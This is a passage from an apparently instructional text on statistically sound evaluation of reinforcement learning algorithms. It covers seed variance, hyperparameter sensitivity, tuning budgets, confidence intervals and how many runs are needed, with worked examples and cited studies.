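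The p-value needs some care because there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and putting the five best runs in one group will almost always produce a "significant" difference. The experiment therefore shows that five runs per algorithm can mislead badly, but not that they usually do. It most undermines papers that ran many seeds and reported only the best few, which Henderson and colleagues found was not uncommon.

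### What newer algorithms changed

These experiments are old, and newer methods have largely replaced three of the four algorithms, although PPO is still widely used. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) rechecked the results on seeds more recently in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, always with the same settings. They also tested TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which plan ahead using a learned model of the environment, on 48 of the tasks.

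Their measure is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of the task's range of possible scores. A run's score is its average return over the whole of training. The possible scores on these 48 tasks run from 0 to 1,000:

| Algorithm | Average gap, on 21 tasks where all four algorithms made progress | Tasks where even the 95th percentile run scored under 200 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 26 of 48 |
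| SAC | 20% | 24 of 48 |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% | 19 of 48 |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 17 of 48 |

Tanaka and Mahmood saw gaps of at most 5% in ordinary supervised learning, and they suggest 5% as a reasonable target. None of the four averages is near that target. The averages also hide some severe cases. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO runs failed while the rest learned. The failed runs fell outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean, which is the usual way to report such results.

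Luck matters most when the claimed improvement is small, so two algorithms can be easy to compare even when each has a wide gap between its runs. On five Atari games, the average gap was 17% for DQN and 14% for its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow's near-worst runs still beat DQN's near-best ones.

Tanaka and Mahmood's results support the 2017 warning about seeds, but they don't show whether newer algorithms depend less on reward scale, network size or code. Tanaka and Mahmood also used one configuration per algorithm, so some of the failures may come from settings that didn't suit the task, and a better-tuned PPO might swing the pendulum up every time.

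### Putting a number on sensitivity

In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) study what Tanaka and Mahmood held fixed. They measure how much of an algorithm's performance comes from retuning its hyperparameters for every environment. Excluding network design, they count 16 hyperparameters in DQN, 25 in Rainbow and 41 in DreamerV3.

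They begin by running each configuration h in each environment e with many seeds and averaging the return over training, which gives p(e, h). Returns in one environment may be a hundred times larger than in another, so they convert them to a common scale. The 5th percentile of all results in an environment becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1:

Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

The sensitivity Φ is then the difference between two averages:

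Φ = average over e of [best Γ(e, h) for that e] − best over h of [average Γ(e, h) over all e]

The first term is the algorithm's score with settings tuned separately for each environment. The second is its score with the single configuration that performs best across all environments.

In an invented example, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 200 and 2,200 for a running task and 10 and 40 for a swimming task.

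| Configuration | Running return | Swimming return | Running score | Swimming score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,200 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 1,800 | 31 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| C | 600 | 37 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Tuning for each task selects A for running and C for swimming, which average 0.95. The best shared configuration is B, at 0.75, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.20. Without the common scale, A would look like the best shared choice because running returns are larger.

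An algorithm has a sensitivity of zero under this definition if one learning rate is best in every environment, even if the algorithm fails at nearly every learning rate. The definition measures the need to retune between environments, not the difficulty of finding a good configuration.

A sensitivity of 0.20 might come from one hyperparameter or from a dozen, so Adkins and colleagues add a second measure, the effective hyperparameter dimensionality. This is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be tuned separately for each environment, with the rest kept at their values in the best shared configuration, to reach 95% of the score obtained by tuning them all separately.

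In the example, suppose A and B differ only in learning rate, and B and C only in the entropy coefficient. The target is 95% of 0.95, or about 0.90. If only the learning rate may vary between the runner and the swimmer, the runner can switch from B to A but the swimmer must keep B, and the average is 0.85. If only the entropy coefficient may vary, the swimmer can switch to C, and the average is again 0.85. Reaching 0.90 requires varying both hyperparameters, so the dimensionality is 2.

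### Better scores that need more tuning

Adkins and colleagues tested their measures on PPO and six variants. Each variant uses a form of normalisation, which people often say makes an algorithm easier to tune. Three of them normalise the advantage, the algorithm's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. The most common method subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the standard deviation, so a tenfold change in the reward is cancelled before it reaches the policy.

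The researchers varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and value networks, the entropy coefficient, and λ, which controls how much return estimates rely on collected rewards rather than the value network's predictions. Trying five values of each gave 625 configurations. They ran each of the seven algorithms 200 times per configuration in each of five simulated bodies, for a total of about 4.4 million runs.

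| Variant | Score when tuned per environment | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, normalised within each batch | Higher | Higher, but by less than the score |
| Advantage, divided by the spread of returns (two versions) | Higher | Higher, and by more than the score |
| Value targets, compressed with a logarithm | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher |
| Observations, normalised or compressed (two versions) | Little change | Perhaps slightly lower |

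No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. The score of the best shared configuration equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so a variant that raises both helps someone who can't retune only if it raises the score more. Batch normalisation of the advantage does this. Dividing by the spread of returns raises the sensitivity more, which leaves that user worse off, although a paper that tunes for each environment would report it as an improvement.

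The gains in tuned performance also varied by environment. With the best settings listed in the appendix, all three advantage variants did worse than plain PPO on Ant, a four-legged walker, but clearly better on Walker2d, which has two legs.

The best single hyperparameter to retune depended on the variant. For plain PPO it was λ. The entropy coefficient came second, and its best value ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 across the five bodies. For both variants that divide by the spread of returns, the best one to retune was the value network's learning rate.

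Several choices limit the result. The five bodies are fairly similar, although dropping any one of them left the overall pattern mostly unchanged. Three of the four hyperparameters were tested at values a factor of 10 apart, and a finer grid might give a different sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues also excluded configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs and ignored any diverging runs in the remaining configurations, so a setting that diverged in 5% of runs was scored only on the other 95%.

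The trade-off between tuned score and sensitivity does not always hold. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) applied the same measure to variants of SAC. One variant, which estimates returns over several steps of stored experience, reached a clearly higher tuned score than SAC at about the same sensitivity.

These findings are compatible with those of Tanaka and Mahmood, who found that normalising the layers of PPO's networks made scores vary less between runs. They normalised a different quantity and never changed the hyperparameters. An algorithm can give the same score on every seed and still need its hyperparameters retuned for each environment.

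### Do good settings carry over?

In 2019, researchers introduced SiMPLe, an algorithm for learning Atari games from only 100,000 actions, and it beat Rainbow, the leading method. Another group then retuned Rainbow for short training and beat SiMPLe. The winner was the same Rainbow algorithm with different hyperparameters, as Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*.

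Obando-Ceron and colleagues then tested how often such retuning is necessary. They did about 108,000 runs, training that retuned agent and a variant of DQN on 26 Atari games with both short and long training. For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values and measured how much the rankings changed between conditions. They treated values with overlapping results as tied, so small differences had less influence than in an ordinary rank correlation.

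Good values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short to long training. The similarity between agents is not very surprising, since both are forms of Q-learning. One of the settings that most needed retuning for longer training was a tiny constant in the Adam optimiser, used mainly to prevent division by very small numbers. Good values differed most between games. For example, the best batch sizes for Kangaroo could be the worst for Gopher.

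The comparison between those conditions is slightly unfair. The score uses the difference between a value's highest and lowest rank, which can grow but never shrink as conditions are added. There were 26 games but only two agents and two lengths of training, so the score would tend to be worst across games even if all the shifts in rank were random. This doesn't affect the reversal between Kangaroo and Gopher, which doesn't depend on the score.

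Settings may transfer between tasks better for some algorithms than for others. In *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), which used small games based on Agar.io, PPO often collapsed with settings tuned on a different game, while DQN hardly changed. SAC sometimes did better with settings tuned on another game than with those tuned on the game it was playing. This suggests the tuning was noisy, since a thorough search should have found the better settings. The paper used three seeds per configuration and acknowledges that this was too few.

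Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in a much larger study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They studied a different kind of learning, offline learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. They trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets, with about 200 configurations for most pairs of algorithm and dataset.

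Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of those pairs. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, the two kinds of variation were about the same size, so it is hard to tell whether one of them scored higher because of its settings or its seeds.

To find out which hyperparameters mattered, Omi and colleagues correlated each one's value with the score. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On simulated robots and mazes, the most important hyperparameter was the discount factor for one algorithm, the width of the network for another and the strength of a penalty on the policy for a third. It often changed between environments too. For ACT, which predicts several actions at a time, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of actions per prediction mattered most on a kitchen task and several others.

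This method detects hyperparameters for which higher values are better or lower values are better, but it can miss those that work best in the middle of their range. If both extremes do badly, the correlation can be close to zero however much the setting matters. Learning rates often behave this way, so the method could understate their importance on the robot tasks.

Omi and colleagues also tried to produce better default settings for six algorithms. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of configurations from each of a set of environments and took the median value of each hyperparameter. They tested these defaults on 25 environments left out of the calculation. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the recorded data, the average score (leaving out the top and bottom quarters) was 0.47 with the software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 after full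 tuning. The new defaults therefore achieved half the improvement of full tuning without any trials on the test environments.

Both large studies can be right. The ranking of individual values may change between environments while the ranges of good values still overlap, and a median will tend to fall in the overlap. But offline learning is probably the easier case, because an online agent with a poor setting also collects poor data, which makes the rest of its training worse.

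### A check that needs about a hundred runs

A designer can't train 625 configurations 200 times each, but she can roughly estimate sensitivity with far less training. Suppose the docking robot has to work in three rooms.

1. Choose rooms as varied as the ones the robot will meet, and include a hard one. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that balancing a simple pendulum worked across most settings, while HalfCheetah was the most sensitive of its four tasks. Three easy rooms would make almost any configuration look dependable.

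2. Score each run by the task metric. A success rate runs from 0 to 1 in every room, so it needs no percentiles. Count a run that diverges as a failure instead of dropping it.

3. Start from the current configuration and change one setting at a time, once up and once down. With PPO, she might multiply and divide the reward scale by 10, the entropy coefficient by 10 and the learning rate by 3, and try a higher and a lower λ. With the original, that makes nine configurations. Three seeds in each of three rooms comes to 81 runs.

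4. Find the best configuration for each room and the best one for all three rooms together. The difference between their average success rates is a first estimate of the sensitivity.

5. Run those winners again on five new seeds and recalculate. There are at most six combinations of configuration and room to repeat, so this takes no more than 30 runs.

The last step removes the luck in the winning scores, which could otherwise be mistaken for sensitivity. Suppose all nine configurations were equally good, and each three-seed average had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. In each room, the highest of the nine averages would exceed the true rate by about 0.15. The best shared configuration would exceed it by only about 0.09, because averaging over three rooms cancels some of the luck. Without the last step, she would measure a sensitivity of about 0.06 when the real figure was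 zero.

Changing the reward scale and the entropy coefficient in separate runs helps a researcher find the cause of a problem. Multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect on exploration as dividing the coefficient by 10, unless the algorithm normalises its advantages. However, only the larger reward increases the size of the value network's targets. If training fails only with the larger reward, the value network is the likely cause.

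Changing one setting at a time can't reveal failures that occur only when several settings change together. Drawing the other eight configurations at random from the same ranges would catch some of these failures, but with so few runs she couldn't tell which setting was responsible. Changing one at a time is probably more useful for a first check, because she can see which settings to retune when the robot moves to a new room.

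Suppose the average success rate on the new seeds is 0.86 with separate tuning and 0.82 with one shared configuration, so the sensitivity is about 0.04. If she had tuned her own method for each room and run a competing method on its default settings, a lead of 0.03 could come entirely from the tuning.

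## Choosing hyperparameters and comparing algorithms fairly

If the docking robot's designer tries 20 configurations and keeps the one with the highest success rate, that one is probably good but also had lucky runs. She can correct for the luck by testing it again. Comparing her algorithm with someone else's is harder, because the two may have had very different amounts of tuning.

### Why the best of many trials looks too good

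To see the effect of luck alone, suppose all 20 configurations have a true success rate of 0.70, and the results of single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so with one run each, the winner will score about 0.79.

Averaging each configuration over five seeds divides the noise by √5. The winner's expected lead falls to 1.87/√5, or 0.84 standard deviations of a single run, and its expected score falls to about 0.74. If the designer then runs the winner on fresh seeds, its expected score is 0.70 whether it was chosen using one seed or five, because the new runs are independent of the ones used to choose it.

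| Configurations tried | Lead of the best, one seed each | Lead of the best, five seeds each | Lead on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 0 |

(All leads are in standard deviations of a single run.)

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) call this maximisation bias in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a researcher can keep raising an algorithm's reported score just by testing more configurations, without improving the algorithm. In a real search, some configurations are better than others, so part of the top scorer's lead is genuine, but the tuning scores alone don't show how much.

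Some papers also inflate scores by reporting the best evaluation score an agent reached at any point in training instead of its score at the end. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that this practice had reversed a published comparison on Atari games. An algorithm called CURL had seemed better than an older one, DER, but CURL's score came from a protocol that used a maximum. Under the same protocol, DER scored far above CURL.

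### Tune on some seeds, test on others

The remedy is to choose the configuration with one set of runs and measure it with another. This procedure combines the advice of Patterson and colleagues with a recipe from *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, by Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu:

1. **Declare the search.** Write down which hyperparameters and reward constants may vary, over what ranges, how many runs the search may use and which task metric will decide the winner.

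2. **Set aside test seeds.** They should differ from the tuning seeds in everything random, including the network's first weights, the robot's starting positions and, if the rooms vary, the rooms.

3. **Search on the tuning seeds.** If the best value of a setting lies at the end of its range, a better one may lie outside it. Widen the range and count the extra runs.

4. **Freeze the configuration.** The training length and the code should stay fixed too.

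5. **Run it on the test seeds and report every run.** That includes any run that diverges.

Resuming tuning after seeing the test score undoes the separation between tuning and test seeds. If the designer sees 0.70, changes the learning rate and tests again on the same seeds, the results on those seeds have influenced her choice of configuration, so she needs new test seeds.

The test score is an unbiased estimate of the frozen configuration's performance, but that configuration may not be the best in the search space. Patterson and colleagues warn that 100 test runs can give a very narrow interval around the score of a configuration that won the search by luck. We can infer little from that interval about how well the algorithm could perform with ideal settings, and it doesn't account for how much the result would vary if someone repeated the search.

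They suggest estimating this by resampling each configuration's recorded runs, averaging each new sample, picking the highest average, and repeating many times. This shows how unstable the choice is, but as they describe it, the average of those maxima would still be too high. With 20 equally good configurations and ten runs each, it would exceed the true value by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for picking the best once, because resampling adds noise. A separate set of test seeds is therefore still necessary.

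### What happened on the test seeds

Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing itself up, and SAC on Pendulum. They used random search, DEHB (the tool that Dierkes and colleagues later used to search over reward weights and hyperparameters together) and PB2. PB2 trains several agents at once, and partway through it replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones and changes their settings. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs. These are some of the results, with lower scores better:

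| Task and tool | Tuning seeds | Score on tuning seeds | Score on test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Acrobot, random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Acrobot, random search | 10 | 108 | 100 |
| Acrobot, DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| Acrobot, DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Pendulum, random search | 1 | 89 | 168 |
| Pendulum, random search | 10 | 145 | 150 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 1 | 78 | 841 |

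Random search on Acrobot behaves as the theory predicts. With one tuning seed, the chosen configuration does much worse on new seeds than on the tuning seed, and the gap closes with more tuning seeds. Eimer and colleagues conclude that using more than three tuning seeds generally made test scores worse, because each configuration takes more compute to evaluate. Several of their results fit this conclusion, but random search did about as well with ten seeds as with three on both tasks.

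The DEHB result on Acrobot is harder to explain. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step, so a score of 465 means the agents almost always failed. If a configuration works on only about one seed in ten, the chance that it works on all five tuning seeds is about one in 100,000. Lucky seeds can't plausibly explain the whole gap, so something else probably differed between the tuning runs and the test runs. The separate test was still worth doing because it revealed the failure.

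This also weakens Eimer and colleagues' claim that search tools with a budget of ten runs matched or beat the best single seeds from sweeps of 125 runs. The comparison used scores on the tuning seeds, including DEHB's score of 71 on Acrobot, which became 341 on the test seeds.

A second experiment is better evidence, because it used ten unseen test seeds throughout. It covered three simulated bodies and three video games, with budgets of 16 and 64 runs, and compared the tools with hand-tuned settings from earlier papers. The paper that supplied the settings for the games had spent 810 runs on a grid search. Averaged over the three tasks in each group, the ranks were:

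| | Bodies, 16 runs | Bodies, 64 runs | Games, 16 runs | Games, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Hand-tuned settings | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Random search | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

DEHB did slightly better than hand tuning with 64 runs, less than a twelfth of the games' tuning budget of 810. But with three tasks per group, a difference of 0.3 in average rank is one place on one task. The saving also depends on whether a run means one training or one configuration. The tools scored each configuration across five seeds, so if the budget counts configurations, 64 runs mean 320 trainings, about 40% of 810. The results support using a search tool, but they don't establish how much computation it saves.

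### Four ways to search

| Method | How it picks the next configuration | Cost | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | The designer judges the last result | Her time, plus runs that usually happen one after another | None, unless she keeps a log |
| Grid | Every combination of listed values | Multiplies with each added setting | The list of values defines the whole search |
| Random | Draws from declared ranges | Any number of runs she chooses | Ranges, number of draws and the generator's seed |
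| Model-based | Predicts from past results which settings look promising | Any number of runs, but later ones must wait for earlier ones | Ranges, budget, the tool's own settings and a log of trials |

Grid search quickly becomes impractical as the number of hyperparameters grows. Seven hyperparameters with three values each give 3⁷ = 2,187 configurations, before any repeats on other seeds. Grid search also wastes runs when only one or two hyperparameters matter. If the learning rate matters and the batch size doesn't, a three-by-three grid tests only three useful settings in nine runs, while nine random draws test nine different learning rates.

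The number of random draws needed to find a configuration in the best 5% of the search space doesn't depend on how many settings there are. Twenty draws have a 64% chance of including at least one, and 59 have a 95% chance. The designer still has to identify the good configuration from noisy results, and even the best 5% of a badly chosen space may not be any good.

Eimer and colleagues found that performance mostly changed gradually as a hyperparameter moved away from its best value, and that hyperparameters hardly interacted on the two tasks where they checked. Both properties help automated search. One or two hyperparameters usually accounted for most of the effect on performance, but which ones varied between tasks, so Eimer and colleagues recommend searching over every setting that might matter. The search tools themselves typically added less than five minutes of computing time per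 search.

Random search is a sensible start for a designer with a small compute budget because it is simple, its runs can all happen at once, and a reader can repeat it from a few lines of description. DEHB did better on the harder tasks, so it is worth the extra setup when each run takes a lot of compute. Hand tuning can also find good settings, especially if the designer understands the algorithm, but other people can't reproduce it because it depends on her judgement.

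### How a larger budget creates a winner

Suppose a researcher compares a new method with a baseline, trying 100 configurations of her method and five of the baseline, with one run each. If the two algorithms are identical and every configuration is equally good, her method's best score will be higher on average by 2.51 − 1.16, or about 1.3 standard deviations. Each of the 105 runs is equally likely to score highest, so her method wins about 95% of the time.

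Testing on fresh seeds would remove this lead, since it is all luck. But in practice configurations differ, and a longer search finds better ones. Assume that the true success rates of both algorithms' configurations have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that each run adds noise of 0.05:

| | New method, 100 trials | Baseline, 5 trials | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during tuning | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
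| Same configuration on fresh seeds | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The algorithms are still identical, but the new method leads by 0.12 on fresh seeds, and running 1,000 seeds would confirm that lead. The researcher has correctly measured that one configuration is better than another, but she would be wrong to attribute the difference to the algorithm.

Algorithms being compared have to get equal tuning budgets. Patterson and colleagues suggest giving each the same number of configurations. For example, if one algorithm has a single hyperparameter tested at six values, an algorithm with two hyperparameters gets a three-by-two grid. With a search tool, both should get the same number of iterations, training steps and seeds. The algorithm with more hyperparameters will be less thoroughly tuned, which seems fair because its users will have the same problem. If one algorithm takes three times as long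 to train, researchers also have to decide whether to equalise runs or computing time, and report which they chose.

Equal tuning budgets don't make a comparison completely fair, because the inventor of a method has usually spent months adjusting it before the official search begins. Patterson and colleagues recommend putting extra effort into tuning the baseline, or testing on tasks where the baseline's own inventors tuned it.

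The 2018 paper that introduced SAC compared it with DDPG on several tasks, including HalfCheetah. Patterson and colleagues repeated the HalfCheetah comparison with 30 runs instead of five, and SAC at first scored lower than reported. It reached the published average only when they added 10,000 steps of random exploration at the start, an option in the code that the paper didn't mention. They matched the published results most closely by also keeping only the best five of 30 seeds. Selecting seeds this way would raise an average by about 1.4 standard deviations, though the match doesn't prove that the original team did it.

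They then gave DDPG better settings from a later public benchmark. With these settings and no exploration phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The exploration phase helped both algorithms considerably. These results show that much of the original gap on HalfCheetah came from how the researchers had set up DDPG. They don't overturn SAC's wider reputation, because they cover only one task and some of the better DDPG settings weren't common knowledge in 2018.

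### Reporting performance against budget

Even when two algorithms get equal tuning budgets, which one performs better can depend on the size of the budget. Suppose the best configuration found for algorithm A is expected to succeed 70% of the time after five trials and 74% after 50, while B's figures are 60% and 82%. A is then the better choice for a researcher who can run only five trials and B for one who can run 50, but readers can't tell this from a paper that reports only the final scores.

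*Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge and colleagues, proposes reporting the expected best score for every number of trials up to the full budget. Researchers can calculate this from a single search. If five random configurations scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the expected best score from two trials is the average of the higher score in each of the ten possible pairs, which is 0.67. In the paper's examples from language processing, which model was best consistently depended on the budget.

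The 2019 formula allows the same configuration to come up twice in one draw, which gives 0.64 in this example. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the formula is biased and tends to give values that are too low, and derived an unbiased one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, then compared three formulas by how often each led to the wrong choice of model. The two biased formulas led to the fewest mistakes, probably because their estimates varied less. For most readers, having the curve at all will matter more than which formula is used.

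In reinforcement learning, if each trial is a single run, its score depends partly on the random seed. The curve of best score against number of trials then keeps rising even when all the configurations are equally good. Averaging each trial over several seeds reduces this problem, and retesting the best configurations on new seeds removes it.

### One configuration for every environment

A researcher can also require each algorithm to use a single configuration in every environment. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for this in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. They run every configuration a few times in each environment, then replace each score with the share of all recorded runs in that environment that did worse. They pick the configuration with the highest average and run it many more times. Its score corresponds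 to the shared-configuration term in Adkins and colleagues' sensitivity measure.

To see how reliable the usual approach is, the researchers first collected 250 runs of every configuration of four algorithms in six small environments. From these they simulated 10,000 papers that tuned each algorithm separately for each environment, using far fewer runs. The table gives the share of papers that ranked the algorithms wrongly:

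| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With one shared configuration, three tuning runs were enough to produce the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulated papers. The whole experiment took about 1,760 hours of processor time, compared with about 2,210 for separate tuning with ten runs.

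The comparison somewhat favors the new method. A single ranking over six environments is easier to get right than six separate rankings, and the simulated papers used 250 runs to evaluate the chosen configuration. Rankings within individual environments were still unreliable. The two top-ranked algorithms were also tuned over 72 configurations each, while the other two were tuned over 48.

Using one configuration for every environment also changes what the comparison measures. DeepQ, a variant of DQN, looked dependable when the researchers tuned it for each environment, but with one configuration for all six, it did worse than choosing actions at random in Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

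When the configuration for all six environments was chosen using only two random ones, the ranking varied widely between simulated papers, even with 100 runs per configuration. Researchers commonly tune Atari agents on a few games and then report results on all of them, so their rankings may be unreliable too, although six small tasks can't show how large the problem is on Atari.

### When the search space decides the winner

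Even with equal budgets and plenty of seeds, researchers still choose which settings to search, and that choice can change the conclusion. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this on an image classification task that an earlier study had used to compare Adam with simpler optimisers such as stochastic gradient descent. When they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, the simpler optimisers performed better. When they also tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam's formula, all the optimisers performed about equally well.

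The confidence intervals in the first comparison supported the wrong general conclusion because they measured only the noise between runs and did not account for the choice of search space. The example is relevant to reinforcement learning too, because epsilon also mattered in Obando-Ceron and colleagues' Atari runs.

Cooper and colleagues propose a strict standard using a thought experiment in which a demon with limited computing time tries to mislead a reader about whether algorithm A beats algorithm B. The demon may choose any hyperparameter search space and any seeds from an allowed set, and may delete results. If it could produce evidence both that A beats B and that A doesn't, the reader should believe neither. Cooper and colleagues prove that some search procedures meet this standard, including a modified random search. Such a procedure can't support contradictory conclusions within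 the time limit, but its conclusion may still be false.

In hindsight, it is reasonable to call the second search in the optimiser example the better experiment and give it more weight, because it included a setting that Adam needed. But a researcher who has run only the first search can't know which setting she left out. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which restates the argument, accepts that there is no universal defence and that what counts as a reasonable search depends partly on what other researchers accept.

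A designer can apply a weaker version of the test without the formal logic by repeating the comparison with a second search space that a critic might have chosen, such as one with wider ranges and an extra setting for the baseline. If the winner changes, she should report that the result depends on the search space.

### Intervals over runs

Say the robot's frozen configuration has success rates of 0.70, 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90 on five test seeds. The mean is 0.82 and the sample standard deviation, s, is 0.076. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean of n runs is:

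mean ± t × s / √n

The multiplier t widens the interval because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. The robot's interval is therefore 0.82 ± 0.09, or 0.73 to 0.91. Patterson and colleagues advise against plotting the standard error, s/√n, alone. Here it would give a band of ± 0.03, which would make the result look far more certain than it is.

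The n in the formula counts training runs. Testing one trained robot in 10,000 trials would measure that robot very precisely, but it wouldn't show how well the algorithm would train another.

Unlike the formula, a bootstrap interval doesn't assume that scores are roughly normal. To compute one, the designer draws five values from her five results, with repeats allowed, and takes their mean. She does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were too narrow with only three runs.

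No method can reliably account for a failure that doesn't appear in the sample. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of DQN runs on Puddle World performed very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these, and in one example where this happened, most of the intervals missed the true mean. In this case, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 were enough for a good estimate of the mean.

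Even an accurate mean can fail to match any agent's performance. In the 2024 study, about 70% of DQN runs on Cartpole scored around 20 and the rest around 250, so the mean was far from both groups. A designer who will install a single trained robot should show the individual runs or give a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of trained agents' scores. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink toward zero width as she adds runs.

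A confidence interval for the difference between two algorithms' scores is a better basis for comparison than whether their separate intervals overlap. The designer can narrow this interval by giving both algorithms the same rooms and starting positions on each seed, so that a hard room lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. The environment needs its own random generator to keep the rooms the same. With a shared generator, a larger network would use more random numbers to set its initial weights, and the two robots would end up in different rooms.

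Making several comparisons requires wider confidence intervals. If a researcher compares five algorithms with a baseline using 95% intervals, the chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real can reach about 23%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Patterson and colleagues describe the simplest correction, which is to divide the allowed error by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, this gives 99% intervals.

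### Combining scores from many tasks

Benchmarks with dozens of games need a single summary score, but the usual choices, the mean and the median, both have weaknesses. If an algorithm scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 9 on eight games, where 1 is human level, the mean is about 1.5, and about three quarters of that comes from the 9. The median is 0.35, and it wouldn't change if the 0.1 fell to 0 or the 9 rose to 90.

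Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In this example, it is the average of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, which is 0.40. They calculate it over all runs of all games together, and estimate a confidence interval by resampling the runs within each game.

The Atari 100k benchmark has 26 games and gives the agent about two hours of play in each. Most papers on it had used three to five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each and found that the uncertainty in median scores became small only with 50 to 100 runs. Using the median, they needed 25 runs to show reliably that one algorithm was 25% better than another, and 100 runs to show a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals than the median at every number of runs.

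On a single task, the interquartile mean can hide the most important results. If one training run in five produces a robot that never docks, dropping the lowest quarter of runs removes every failure. Patterson and colleagues saw DQN agents that flew off the screen in Lunar Lander or walked into the cliff in every episode of Cliff World, and they argue that throwing out such runs ignores the algorithm's faults. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks where some are trivial and others nearly impossible, which they say is the use its inventors intended.

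### How many seeds?

A standard calculation gives the number of runs that each algorithm needs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, introduced it to many researchers in the field. For a 95% test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, when runs have standard deviation σ:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to 80% power. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma applies the formula with a standard deviation of 0.05, measured across his own training runs. He needs 16 seeds per algorithm to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

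With the robot's standard deviation of 0.076, detecting a 5-point gain takes 37 seeds. But she estimated the standard deviation from only five runs, and the true value could easily be 40% lower or almost three times as high, so the number of seeds needed could be from about 13 to 300. A practical approach is to run ten, recalculate and then decide on the final number. She shouldn't keep adding runs until the difference becomes significant, because that is another way of selecting a lucky result.

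Three runs may be enough when the difference is very large compared with the noise, provided the algorithm doesn't fail on occasional seeds. But Patterson and colleagues warn that even 30 runs can be too few when scores are heavily skewed.

### What one large run can establish

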